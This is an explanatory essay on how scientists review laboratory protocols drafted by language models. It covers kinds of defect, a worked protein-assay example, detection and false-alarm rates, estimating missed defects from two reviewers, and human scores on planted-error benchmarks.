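# What expert reviewers catch in machine-generated experimental protocols

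## Protocols, defects and what a review decides

A laboratory protocol gives step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It lists materials and quantities, specifies the conditions of each step (temperature, time, speed) and includes experimental controls, the comparison samples that show whether a result has the claimed cause. An experiment plan sets out what to test and how, but doesn't include every bench step. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write both, and a scientist often has to approve the draft before a person or a robot carries it out. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on simulating protocols before anyone runs them, notes that evaluation of machine-generated procedures still relies mainly on expert review.

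### What a protocol contains

Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018) read 530 published and unpublished protocols and consulted working scientists to draw up the 17-element checklist in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*. Five elements identify the document: title, author, version, licence and provenance (where the protocol came from and what it modifies). Four describe the protocol's purpose, applications, advantages and limitations. Seven cover what the experimenter needs, including the organism or sample, equipment, reagents, recipes for solutions and disposable items such as pipette tips. The last is the procedure, a numbered list of steps with timings, safe pause points, warnings and troubleshooting advice.

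Human-written protocols leave out many of the items on this list. When the same team checked 24 of them for procedural detail, it found warnings and similar alerts in eight of the 12 from the journal *Plant Methods*, one of the seven from *BioTechniques* and none of the five unpublished ones. One protocol from each journal included troubleshooting advice. Vague wording was common enough that the team collected examples, such as "Store the samples at room temperature until sample digestion", which doesn't give an exact temperature or storage time.

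Laboratories fill gaps in written protocols with tacit knowledge, which experienced workers use but seldom write down. A technician who has digested a hundred samples knows how long to leave them. A new student may need the time written down, and a robot certainly does. So a missing detail is a defect only if whoever will do the work needs it, and a reviewer has to know who that is. A reviewer who objected to every missing checklist item would reject much of the published literature.

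### What the reviewer decides

The reviewer has to judge whether the protocol is complete, whether it would answer the question it was written for (its scientific validity) and whether it is safe. These judgments come before the sign-off, the recorded decision that the work may go ahead.

A protocol can be complete in every detail and still test the wrong thing. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the robotic version of this problem, in which software translates a flawed protocol directly into instrument commands. The resulting code may be valid and run without any visible error, even though the experiment is scientifically invalid.

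In the United States, the safety judgement also has a legal side. The federal laboratory standard, issued by the workplace regulator OSHA, requires an employer's safety plan to set out which procedures need approval before work begins (*Implementing the OSHA Lab Standard*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2017). The standard also defines a chemical hygiene officer as an employee with the training or experience to give technical guidance on that plan. The definition does not require the officer to know the particular experiment. Different people may well be best placed to spot a dangerous reagent and a missing control, and a form marked only "approved" does not show which of them read the draft.

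### Kinds of defect

A defect is anything in a protocol that would make the experiment fail, mislead or cause harm. To test their software for repairing protocols, Li and colleagues damaged sound protocols in four ways, and their examples illustrate the main kinds of defect.

An error of commission is something stated wrongly, such as an incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C. An error of omission is something missing, such as the quenching step that should stop a labelling reaction before the cells are washed. An inconsistency is a conflict between two steps that may each look fine alone, such as preparing one number of samples and later using reagents for another. Ambiguity leaves the reader unable to tell what to do, as when "add 500 µL" of a named salt solution becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer".

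A hazard is a feature of a protocol that could injure people or damage property or the environment. Hazards need their own heading because even a scientifically perfect protocol can contain them.

In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead sort errors by the part of the instruction that fails: the action, the object it applies to, the parameter, or the state that earlier steps should have produced. Under this scheme, the missing quenching step would probably count as a state error in the washing step that follows it. Two studies can therefore report different mixes of errors for the same protocols, so readers need to check how each study defines its errors before comparing results.

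The kinds of defect are still worth counting separately, because reviewers can find one kind far more often than another. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors searched the written security requirements of web applications for faults. Those using a guide that had them compare each specification with a standard list of requirements found 92.4% of the omissions but only 42.6% of the incorrect facts. A second group, using another inspection method, found 32.2% and 31%. The overall figures, 60% against 40%, don't show that most of the guide's advantage lay in omissions. The percentages will not carry over to bench protocols, but the mechanism plausibly does, since a reader needs some idea of what ought to be there, from memory or from a list, to notice that something is absent.

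### A worked example: the protein assay

A common and harmless laboratory task is to measure how much protein a sample contains. The experimenter adds a dye that turns from brown to blue when it binds protein, then measures how much light the mixture absorbs at a wavelength of 595 nanometres. Standards, which are solutions of known protein concentration, give a curve from which to read off the unknown samples. Suppose a model drafts this protocol for ten samples:

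1. Prepare 5 mL of dye reagent.
2. Pipette 10 µL of each of the 10 samples and 8 protein standards into a 96-well plate, in triplicate.
3. Add 200 µL of dye reagent to each well and mix well.
4. Read the absorbance at 595 nm.
5. Plot the standard curve and read off the protein concentration of each sample.

It reads smoothly, and it has four defects.

The dye volumes are inconsistent. Eighteen solutions in triplicate fill 54 wells, which need 10.8 mL at 200 µL each, but the 5 mL from step 1 runs out after 25 wells. A reviewer can catch this without knowing any chemistry, because every number is in the protocol. They do have to multiply figures from three separate steps, none of which looks odd by itself.

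The plate has no blank wells, which is an error of omission. A blank holds the dye and the liquid but no protein. In the guide to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Pierce Bradford Plus Protein Assay Kit*, the user subtracts the average blank reading from all the others. Nothing in the draft points to the gap, so the reviewer must already know that this kind of assay needs a blank. Two competent reviewers might disagree about whether the defect is fatal or minor. Subtracting one constant shifts samples and standards together, so a careful analyst could still get concentrations from the uncorrected curve. But the analyst would lose the zero point, and with it an easy way to tell a bad reagent from a protein-rich sample. Fixing this defect also changes the figures for the first one, because three blank wells bring the total to 57 and the dye to 11.4 mL.

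"Mix well", with no time given before the reading, is an ambiguity, though someone could reasonably class the missing time as an omission because the line between the two is not sharp. Thermo Fisher Scientific uses the same words in its test-tube instructions but follows them with a ten-minute wait. For plates, the company specifies 30 seconds on a shaker and then the same ten minutes. The manual from Bio-Rad, another supplier, sets a minimum of five minutes and a maximum of an hour because the absorbance keeps rising. One technician could read the plate after a minute and another after fifty, and both would have followed the draft. To object, the reviewer must know that the colour takes time to develop.

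The last defect is that the draft gives no safety warning for the dye reagent, which is acidic. Thermo Fisher Scientific's version contains phosphoric acid and methanol, and its guide opens with a warning to wear eye protection, suitable clothing and gloves. The assay would work just as well without a warning, so a reviewer who reads only for the science has no reason to question its absence. To spot the problem, a reviewer must know what the reagent contains or check the safety data sheet.

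The draft contains no error of commission. Changing 595 nm to 465 nm in step 4 would create one, because the dye absorbs most at 465 nm before it binds protein. To catch it, a reviewer would have to know the right value or look it up, since 465 is a believable number.

### Detection and false alarms

A reviewer can also mark a valid step as a mistake. The 200 µL of reagent per well in step 3 is valid. Bio-Rad's manual gives the same volume, and *Diabetes with kidney injury may change the abundance and cargo*, a study of particles in urine, used it with a Thermo Scientific dye. But Thermo Fisher Scientific's plate procedure uses 300 µL, so a reviewer with only that guide might mark 200 µL as wrong. Shao and colleagues point out that where legitimate alternatives exist, disagreement with one reference protocol cannot establish that a protocol is invalid.

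Every judgement of a step therefore has one of four outcomes. Their names come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty that *Beyond detection rate* applies to sustained attention.

| | Reviewer marks the step as defective | Reviewer passes the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is defective** | Hit | Miss |
| **Step is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The detection rate is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps, or of sound protocols, that the reviewer marks as defective. A reviewer who catches the dye volume, the blanks and the reading time but misses the acid has a detection rate of three in four. If the reviewer also objects to the 200 µL, that is one false alarm.

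A checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately. Shao and colleagues compared automatic checkers on protocols with constructed errors. One checker, adapted from a model for medical reasoning, flagged 99.92% of the faulty protocols but also 99.78% of the sound ones, so rejecting every protocol would have worked about as well.

When defects are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a reviewer's flags wrong. In the same comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 55.6% of the faulty steps and 10.6% of the sound ones. Because roughly nine steps in ten were sound, only 36% of its flags fell on a real error. The same effect applies to human reviewers, and a scientist who has investigated several objections and found no error may take the next one less seriously.

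Rates per step and rates per protocol are different quantities and should also be reported in separate columns. A reviewer who wrongly marks only 2% of sound steps would raise at least one false alarm in more than half of protocols with 40 sound steps, if the mistakes are independent.

### How drafts reach the reviewer, and how researchers study the review

In the systems that researchers described in 2026, a draft begins with a typed request. The model consults published methods or a list of the laboratory's instruments and writes the steps. Software then checks, for example, whether the steps are in order and the numbers agree, and the scientist receives the result as text or a diagram. A person approves the draft at this stage in the EOS laboratory agent, which Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) describe in *From Prompts to Protocols*, and in BioMARS 2.0, a cell-culture robot that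 Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built. Other drafts presumably go from a chat window to a colleague's inbox with no check in between. Where software has already passed a draft, the crudest errors should be gone and the remaining text looks finished. This invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

The most direct way to study such reviews is to give experts model-written protocols and collect what they mark as wrong. This produces a list of complaints, but without a full list of the defects, researchers can't tell what the experts missed. Researchers can instead plant errors in a protocol and measure how many the experts find, but the resulting detection rate covers only the errors someone thought to plant. Li and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by testing their software on real mistakes made by teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology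 competition, as well as on 2,000 deliberately damaged protocols.

If several experts grade the same plan, researchers can measure how much the experts agree. Agreement does not show that they are right, since the whole panel may make the same mistake. A feasibility rating is an expert's prediction, based only on the text, of whether a plan would work. Researchers can therefore collect these ratings even for biological work too dangerous to carry out.

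Bench execution, carrying out the protocol in a real laboratory, tests the prediction. It is slow, so samples are small, and a failure may come from the experimenter's technique rather than the text. A laboratory that runs only the protocols reviewers approved also can't find out which of the rejected ones were sound. Controlled experiments on reviewers, in which researchers change one thing, such as the length of a document or whether the reviewer sees a machine's advice, can show what causes reviewers to miss more defects. Many of these experiments come from medicine and software, so applying their results to scientists reviewing protocols requires a further inference.

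## What experts mark as wrong in model-written protocols

In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to convert 100 biology protocols into pseudocode, a notation that resembles a computer program but is meant for human readers. The protocols came from Protocols.io, a public site where scientists share methods. A laboratory scientist checked every line of the conversions and edited the faulty ones. Of the 100 conversions, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed edits to one to three lines, and 17 needed edits to more.

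GPT-4 was converting existing protocols, not designing new ones. It received the full text of each protocol, and the scientist had the same text to check against, so the exercise tested copying more than design. If the human original had no control, a faithful conversion had none either, and the line-by-line comparison gave the scientist no reason to add one. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, so the kinds of fault are more useful than the 59, which is mostly of historical interest.

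The most common fault was a number without a unit, which in most cases would not have stopped a competent scientist. Some of these errors remained even though the team's software checked for missing units and sent the pseudocode back to GPT-4 whenever it found one. Two other faults mattered more. Some conversions left out details that a person would need to complete a step, usually where the original protocol explained at length how to handle a sample. Others named a material, such as a buffer, without giving its composition.

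The corrections were spread very unevenly. The 41 edited files averaged 11.8 edited lines, or about 480 in total. The 24 lightly edited files had at most 72 of these, so the other 17 files averaged at least 24 each. The pseudocode for a typical protocol was only about 17 lines long, so the heavily edited files were probably long protocols or ones the scientist largely rewrote. A run of clean drafts is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

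O'Donoghue and colleagues also had GPT-4 assemble two new protocols from steps in the collection, one for freezing *E. coli* bacteria and one for extracting DNA from an alga that lives in corals. A scientist judged both accurate and complete enough for a competent colleague to follow, and the team ran the bacterial one successfully. However, freezing bacteria is a routine task in any microbiology laboratory, and two protocols are too few to estimate an error rate.

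### Rubrics and ratings

Scientists often adapt a published protocol instead of writing one from scratch. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 test tasks from real adaptations. They work at Benchling, whose platform scientists use for laboratory work, and they compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had modified there for their own experiments. From each difference they drafted a question and a rubric, a list of criteria with points. At least two reviewers, each with a PhD and three or more years as a working scientist, then rated every task. The team kept only tasks with high ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, rubric accuracy and overall quality.

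Such a rubric lists some of what a reviewer would otherwise have to remember. Suppose a scientist doubled the sample volume and then had to increase a wash three steps later. The rubric can include the increased wash, so an answer that omits it loses points even if everything in the answer is correct.

Nine models attempted each task ten times, with access to web search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points on average, and the other eight earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Counting only the best of Opus 5's ten answers for each task would raise its score to 75.3%. From an informal reading of the failures, Sivakumar and colleagues concluded that the models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider most likely to work. The team thinks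 this may explain the weaker results in troubleshooting and adapting procedures.

The missing 40.8% is not an error rate for protocols, because only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure. In the largest group, with 38 tasks, the model audits a plan for things that are missing, out of order or unsupported, which is closer to the reviewer's job than the author's. The team also chose difficult tasks, and no scientists took the test, so we don't know whether a good bench biologist would score 90% or 65%. A language model graded the answers against the rubric. When a different model regraded 20 of the tasks, the average score across all nine systems rose from 41.4% to 47.1%.

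*Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) evaluates machine-written protocols for proteomics, the large-scale analysis of proteins. A researcher filmed each procedure while explaining it aloud, and software built on Google's Gemini 2.5 turned the recording into a written protocol. Human raters compared the results for ten procedures, from simple pipetting to operating a mass spectrometer, with the laboratory's established versions. The average score was 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, technical accuracy, logical flow, safety instructions and formatting.

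That score is good, but the test conditions were favourable. The video supplied many details a model would otherwise have to guess, and the team developed and tested the system in the same laboratory. In a combined score, neat formatting can also offset a missing warning.

A procedure can receive a high score despite a known error. For *LeMat-Synth*, Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025) asked eleven experts in materials science and chemistry to score procedures that language models had extracted from published papers. One extraction listed "flux growth" as the method for growing a crystal instead of the floating-zone technique. The experts' annotation named the correct method, yet the human score was 4.5 out of 5. Another expert might have scored it lower, and measuring how much experts differ requires several of them to grade the same plan, as in the UK AI Security Institute's Long-Form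 Tasks.

### Which faults turn up

Scores are easier to collect than lists of faults. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024) say in *From Intention to Implementation* that researchers lack the patience to label errors in a protocol line by line. Most of what we know about the mix of faults in newly generated protocols therefore comes from scores, worked examples and automatic comparisons, and the evidence is much better for some kinds of fault than for others.

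Of the faults that experts mark, missing detail has the most evidence. Qiu and colleagues compared protocols from BioMARS 2.0 with those from FlashRAG, a general toolkit that retrieves documents and passes them to a language model. They tested both systems on 47 tasks with four underlying models, producing 376 protocols. Software proposed the scores, and domain experts reviewed and confirmed them. BioMARS 2.0 led by 6.74 to 11.32 points out of 30 on content accuracy and by 2.87 to 4.21 out of 10 on procedural detail, the two largest gaps. The researchers attribute the gains to retaining content and operating conditions more completely, so even the accuracy score partly reflects omissions in the weaker drafts.

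One example is a protocol for growing mouse retinal tissue. The BioMARS 2.0 version specified 5% oxygen from day 0 to day 10 and 20% afterwards, along with a schedule for replacing the culture medium. The FlashRAG version specified neither the oxygen levels nor the schedule. A technician who followed it exactly would probably use an ordinary incubator, where oxygen is close to the level in air, and the culture would get too much oxygen for its first ten days.

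Luo and colleagues give a similar example from computational biology. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan a study of gene activity in liposarcoma, a cancer of fat tissue. The plan called for downloading public datasets but didn't name any, and it named quality-control programs without giving the standards to apply. The plan from the researchers' own system listed particular datasets and excluded any cell in which mitochondrial genes made up more than 15% of the activity. An experienced analyst would supply such a cut-off from tacit knowledge. The researchers chose this example to show the strengths of their system, so it can't show how common these omissions are.

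Some tacit knowledge concerns when to stop. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have models carry out computational research on their own, and reports that the plans set high-level goals but passed over the difficulties that make such work hard. In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though the baseline, the standard method it was meant to beat, performed 95% below established results, which made any comparison meaningless. A researcher would have stopped to repair the baseline, but few people would think to write that into a plan.

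Models also omit whole steps. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), models built laboratory protocols from a fixed menu of operations, and the researchers compared the results with reference protocols. The models left out essential steps, added unnecessary ones and put valid steps in the wrong order. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) likewise state in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* that leading models often generate incomplete or inconsistent protocols, though they make this claim to introduce their own method for fixing the problem.

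*Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) reports error counts for protocols that prepare DNA or RNA for sequencing. Ten systems each reconstructed ten common protocols, and a program, not an expert, compared the 100 outputs with reference versions. Every output differed from its reference somewhere, and omissions were far more common than wrong operations. Of the 100 outputs, 88 lacked information that the systems could have recovered, 77 contained unsupported additions, 24 had a wrong operation or target, and eight had an error in the strand or orientation of the DNA. These categories overlap. The systems were reconstructing protocols, as in the *BioPlanner* conversions, so a model that designs an experiment from nothing could fail in other proportions.

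There is little evidence on missing controls. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which software agents try to rediscover published findings through computational experiments, lists the omission of critical control conditions among its types of planning failure. The evidence may be thin partly because a checker who compares a draft with a published protocol can notice only the controls that the published protocol contains, and people leave controls out too. Qiu and colleagues disclose that their own drug tests on retinal tissue, which researchers ran by hand, had no control matched for the drugs' solvent. A machine's draft with the same gap would come without a disclosure, so the reviewer would have to notice it unaided.

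Wrong values are the easiest fault to describe. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* identifies two main categories of error in laboratory work, which are inaccurate or inconsistent parameters and steps in the wrong order. Researchers also find wrong values easy to introduce on purpose when they build tests. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) describes a machine grader for chemical procedures, built on OpenAI's GPT-5. To test it, the researchers took sound procedures and substituted a nonsensical reagent, swapped two critical steps, or did both. They didn't remove anything, so the test could not show whether the grader notices missing steps or details.

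Skowronek and colleagues report that, in their experience, a model writing a protocol from general knowledge may make up details, so they started from video. Invented details are harder to identify, because an "unsupported addition" in an automatic comparison may be an invention or a sensible instruction that the reference lacks. This distinction mattered in a related task, appraising research papers on microbes and cancer. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports that most of what models added to the experts' answers came from the source paper. Outright fabrication was rare. Omissions were more frequent, though most reflected a difference in emphasis.

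### Why an omission is harder to see

Omissions, such as the missing blanks in the protein assay, are harder to spot than wrong values. A reader who doubts a value can look it up, but nothing prompts them to look for something missing, because the surrounding text still reads smoothly.

Experts can also fill gaps in a draft without noticing. Someone who has stained cells for ten years reads "wash the cells" and pictures their own routine, including the pause, the temperature and the step that the draft omits, so the draft seems complete. This makes choosing a reviewer harder, because the experience that qualifies a person to judge a protocol also makes its gaps easier to miss. A newcomer who had to carry out the draft might notice a missing time that the expert overlooked, but would accept a wrong temperature without question.

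Lederbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared expert scores with those of four machine graders. Disagreements typically arose where the published description was vague or incomplete, and the researchers suggest that "experts may infer plausible synthesis details" where a strict machine grader deducts points. In one case, a model's extraction of the synthesis of a graphene nanoribbon, a strip of carbon one atom thick, left out the procedure for transferring the ribbon after growth, which involves a polymer coating, an acid etch and the removal of gold. Three of the machine graders noted the omission and gave between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5, while the human score was 4.75. The team classes the extraction as correct. The case is consistent with the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because the expert may have overlooked the transfer or decided that it isn't part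 of making the material.

Readers find omissions much more easily when they have a list, as the inspectors of security requirements did. Similarly, Skowronek and colleagues' error-checking agent, which compares a video of an experiment with the written protocol, caught 91% of skipped steps but only 53% of subtle errors in execution.

A questionnaire can prompt reviewers to look for omissions, which a request for general comments does not do. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), chemists judged a model's suggestions for where to split a target molecule when planning its synthesis backwards. One question was whether any strategically important splits were "obviously missing". The word "obviously" probably discourages chemists from mentioning less glaring gaps.

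### What a list of faults cannot show

The 59 clean conversions in *BioPlanner* are those in which one scientist found nothing to change, so they may include faults that the scientist missed. Rubrics also miss defects that their criteria don't cover. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), five chemists and pharmacists rated 250 outputs without knowing whether a model or a human expert had produced them. Blinding guards against prejudice for or against machines, but not against faults that all the reviewers overlook.

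What reviewers miss also distorts the apparent mix of faults. If a protocol has ten wrong values and 20 omissions, a reviewer who finds 90% of the wrong values but only 20% of the omissions will mark about nine wrong values and four omissions. A reader of that list would conclude that the model's main weakness is wrong values, although the draft contains twice as many omissions. These rates are invented, but omissions will be underrepresented whenever reviewers find wrong values more reliably. Where experts worked without a reference text, their lists probably understate how much was missing.

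### Estimating the misses from two reviewers

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many defects both reviewers missed. The method comes from ecology, where a biologist estimates the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the population caught the first time.

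Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects in a protocol and reviewer B, working alone, finds 10, six of which A also found. A therefore found 60% of B's defects. If A also found 60% of all the defects, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of shared defects, here 12 × 10 / 6. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so they both missed an estimated four.

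| | B finds the defect | B misses the defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A finds the defect** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **A misses the defect** | 4 | 4 (estimated) | 8 (estimated) |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 (estimated) |

The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. One fewer shared defect would make it 24, and one more would make it about 17. A common correction for small counts gives 19.4, with a standard error of about 3. Someone also has to decide which comments refer to the same defect. If A writes "no blank" and B writes "controls inadequate", counting them as a match gives a lower estimate than counting them separately.

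The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently on the same draft. If B reads A's comments first, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If all ten of the defects B reports come from A's list of 12, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 10 = 12, which would mean that the two reviewers together missed nothing. If someone corrects some of A's findings before B sees the draft, B can't find those defects again, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

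The estimate also assumes that every mark is a real defect. False alarms tend to push it up, because two people seldom make the same unfounded objection. If three of the six steps that only A marked were sound, the correct calculation would be 9 × 10 / 6 = 15, and the original estimate of 20 would be a third too high. Someone therefore has to check the marks before calculating the estimate.

Pairing reviewers with different specialities also inflates the estimate. A chemist who finds 12 defects and a safety officer who finds 10 may share only two findings, even if both do excellent work. The formula then gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 2 = 60, although the overlap is small because the reviewers looked for different things. Such a pair may be better for catching defects, but it is a poor choice for estimating how many remain.

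The assumption most likely to fail is that a defect that is hard for one reviewer to find is no harder than average for the other. It probably fails for omissions, since two experts with the same training may both fill the same gap without noticing. In the imaginary protocol with ten wrong values and 20 omissions, two reviewers with the detection rates given there would each find about 13 defects and share about nine, nearly all of them wrong values. Together they would find about 17 different defects, and the formula would put the total at about 19. They would conclude that they had missed about two defects, when they had missed about 13.

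Estimating each kind of defect separately would in principle remove this bias, because all the omissions in the example are equally hard to find, but the reviewers would share too few findings for a reliable estimate. Each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding any given omission, so both find it only 4% of the time. In about 44% of such reviews, they would have none of the 20 omissions in common, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Measuring how often reviewers catch omissions this hard to find requires protocols whose omissions are already known.

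## How often experts find errors planted in protocols

Researchers take a protocol that works, change or delete a step so that it would fail, and give it to experts who haven't seen the original. Because the researchers planted the error, they know what the experts should find. An expert who finds the error in 19 of 50 such protocols has a detection rate of 38%.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes 125 tasks built around errors planted in protocols. Contracted biologists took a published protocol or one of their own and planted an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that had to produce an unambiguously bad result. They then wrote a question that described the result and asked which error caused it.

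Requiring each planted error to cause a clear failure makes the answers easier to grade, but it excludes many defects that a reviewer should worry about. Omitting the protein assay's blank wells probably wouldn't qualify, and omitting its acid warning certainly wouldn't. An experiment without the right control often runs normally and gives a result that someone then misreads. Scores on planted errors therefore mostly measure whether experts notice what would stop an experiment from working, and they are poor evidence of whether experts catch hazards or threats to scientific validity.

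### Four tests and their human scores

The main tests that use planted errors are designed to measure language models. Developers use them partly to judge whether a model could help someone with little laboratory experience make a biological weapon, and they recruit human experts for comparison. The human results therefore tend to appear as one or two percentages, with little about how the experts worked.

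ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tasks that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and a newer test, TroubleshootingBench. Ivanov published BioLP-bench in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the human scores for BioLP-bench and the original ProtocolQA.

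| Test | Experts | What they read | What they had to answer | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | PhD-level scientists | A published protocol with a planted error, and the bad result | Choose the right fix from a list | 79% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience | The same questions without the list | Write how to fix the procedure | 42% (median expert), 54% (consensus) |
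| BioLP-bench | Graduate students with laboratory experience | A protocol with a critical error and some harmless changes | Name the critical error | 38.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD experts | An unpublished protocol with a subtle or realistic error, and the failed result | Write a short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

The last column mixes different kinds of score. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, the median expert answered 42% of the questions correctly. The 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the score of one expert near the top of the group, and nine or ten of the 12 experts presumably scored no higher. Comparing 54% with 36.4% would therefore mean comparing the pooled answers of 19 people with the score of one strong individual.

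OpenAI doesn't explain how it formed the consensus. The 19 scientists may have discussed each question, or someone may have taken their most common answer, and these methods could give quite different scores. The median of 42% is more useful for a laboratory that asks one colleague to check a draft.

The two benchmarks also tested different kinds of experts. Shanghai AI Lab describes the BioLP-bench group as having at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on experience. Ivanov says he used graduate students because he was short of money, and he doubts that they are comparable with the PhD-level scientists who took ProtocolQA. Some of the drop from 79% to 38.4% may therefore come from differences between the experts rather than the tasks. OpenAI and Shanghai AI Lab don't state a time limit when they report the scores, so it is also unclear how long the experts had.

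How many errors experts find also depends on how much effort they make. Rodriques (2024) reports in *LAB-Bench* that human testers often didn't think the hardest questions, which concern DNA cloning and should take a trained biologist at least ten minutes each, were worth their time. He warns that the human score on those questions may be unreasonably low. A scientist who will have to repeat a failed experiment has more reason to read closely than someone taking a test, though a busy scientist may read less closely.

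The planted errors aren't equally hard to find either. The ones in ProtocolQA, which OpenAI calls "egregious", are in common published procedures. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write down protocols they had used themselves. Anyone who started from a publication had to change at least several steps. Each of the 52 protocols came with three questions, for 156 in total, about faults such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample. The questions depend on tacit knowledge, and the original protocols aren't online to check against.

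Looking things up may have helped the human testers on ProtocolQA. Rodriques reports that testers in LAB-Bench could use any tool they had except AI chat, so an expert could have searched for the published protocol and compared it line by line with the altered one. A reviewer can do the same with a model's draft if it closely follows a known protocol, but not if the procedure is new.

None of the four human scores separates omissions from wrong values. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), ProtocolQA contains both, because its makers modified some steps and deleted others. The experts could therefore have scored much lower on deleted steps than their overall 79%. Sorting their existing answers by type of error would be an easy way to check.

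### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. Answering a question doesn't always require finding an error in a written protocol. Meta reports a human expert score of 22%.

Experts may be better at judging individual options than that number suggests, because a question can have more than one correct option. If a question lists five statements and experts get credit only for judging all five correctly, an expert who is right about each statement 74% of the time would get credit on about 22% of such questions (0.74⁵).

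The same caution applies to a related SecureBio test in molecular biology, where Meta gives a human score of 33%. That is the median for experts who answered only questions relevant to their own expertise, so poor matching of experts to questions can't fully explain low scores on tests like these.

### What the questions give away

ProtocolQA's answer options help experts locate the error. Shanghai AI Lab reproduces a question about a protocol for preparing a sequencing library, in which the experimenter finds very little RNA after a round of copying in step 38. Two of the options change the amount of primer (the short piece of DNA that starts the copying) in step 38, and two others change how long to dry the RNA pellet in step 26c. The remaining option begins "Insufficient". Someone who reads the options first knows which two steps to check before reading the protocol.

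Guessing adds to the score. If the experts knew 72% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options, they would score 79%, because a quarter of the remaining 28% is 7%. If they could always rule out two options, they would need to know only 58% to reach the same score, because half of the remaining 42% is 21%. That 58% is close to the 54% consensus on the open-ended version. Different people took the two versions, so the match may be luck, but ruling out options could account for most of the gap between the two scores.

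The format of the questions can greatly affect how well models score. Meta had experts write two sets of questions about the same kinds of laboratory work. Four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the set where exactly one option was right, and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the set where several could be. The sets contain different questions, so the format may not explain the entire difference.

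The Shanghai AI Lab results show that no fixed discount converts a multiple-choice score into an open-ended one. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score of the models tested on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, 76.9%, but scored only 20.9% on the open-ended BioLP-bench. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 64.8% on ProtocolQA and 45.1% on BioLP-bench. Ivanov noticed similar inconsistencies among earlier models and suspects that the tests may not measure what people think they measure. The two tests might also rank human reviewers in opposite orders.

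The description of how the experiment failed is another clue to the planted error. Suppose the error is reading the protein assay at 465 nm instead of 595 nm. Unbound dye absorbs most at 465 nm, so wells with more protein would give lower readings and the standard curve would slope downwards.

In a ProtocolQA-style question, the expert reads that the curve slopes the wrong way and sees "read at 595 nm" among the answer options. Many people who couldn't have recalled the number would recognise it. Without the options, the expert can still reason backwards from the slope. A downward curve points to the colour measurement, and neither the number of wells nor the volume of dye can explain it, so the expert can rule out most of the protocol.

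BioLP-bench is harder in this respect. As Shanghai AI Lab and Meta describe it, the reader has to find the mistake that would make the protocol fail and ignore harmless changes, and neither description mentions a failed result to reason from. But the reader can infer from the request that there is a mistake. A reader who reaches the last step without finding it will go back and check the numbers, and 465 is one of the few in the assay.

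When a reviewer signs off on a protocol, the experiment hasn't happened yet, there are no options to compare, and the draft may be sound. A reviewer who reads to the end and finds nothing to object to can reasonably approve it.

Testing only broken protocols also hides false alarms. Laurent and colleagues ask for a single important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. A reviewer signing off on a protocol has no such limit and can raise 12 objections when only one is right. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to mix sound protocols with the broken ones and count the objections to both.

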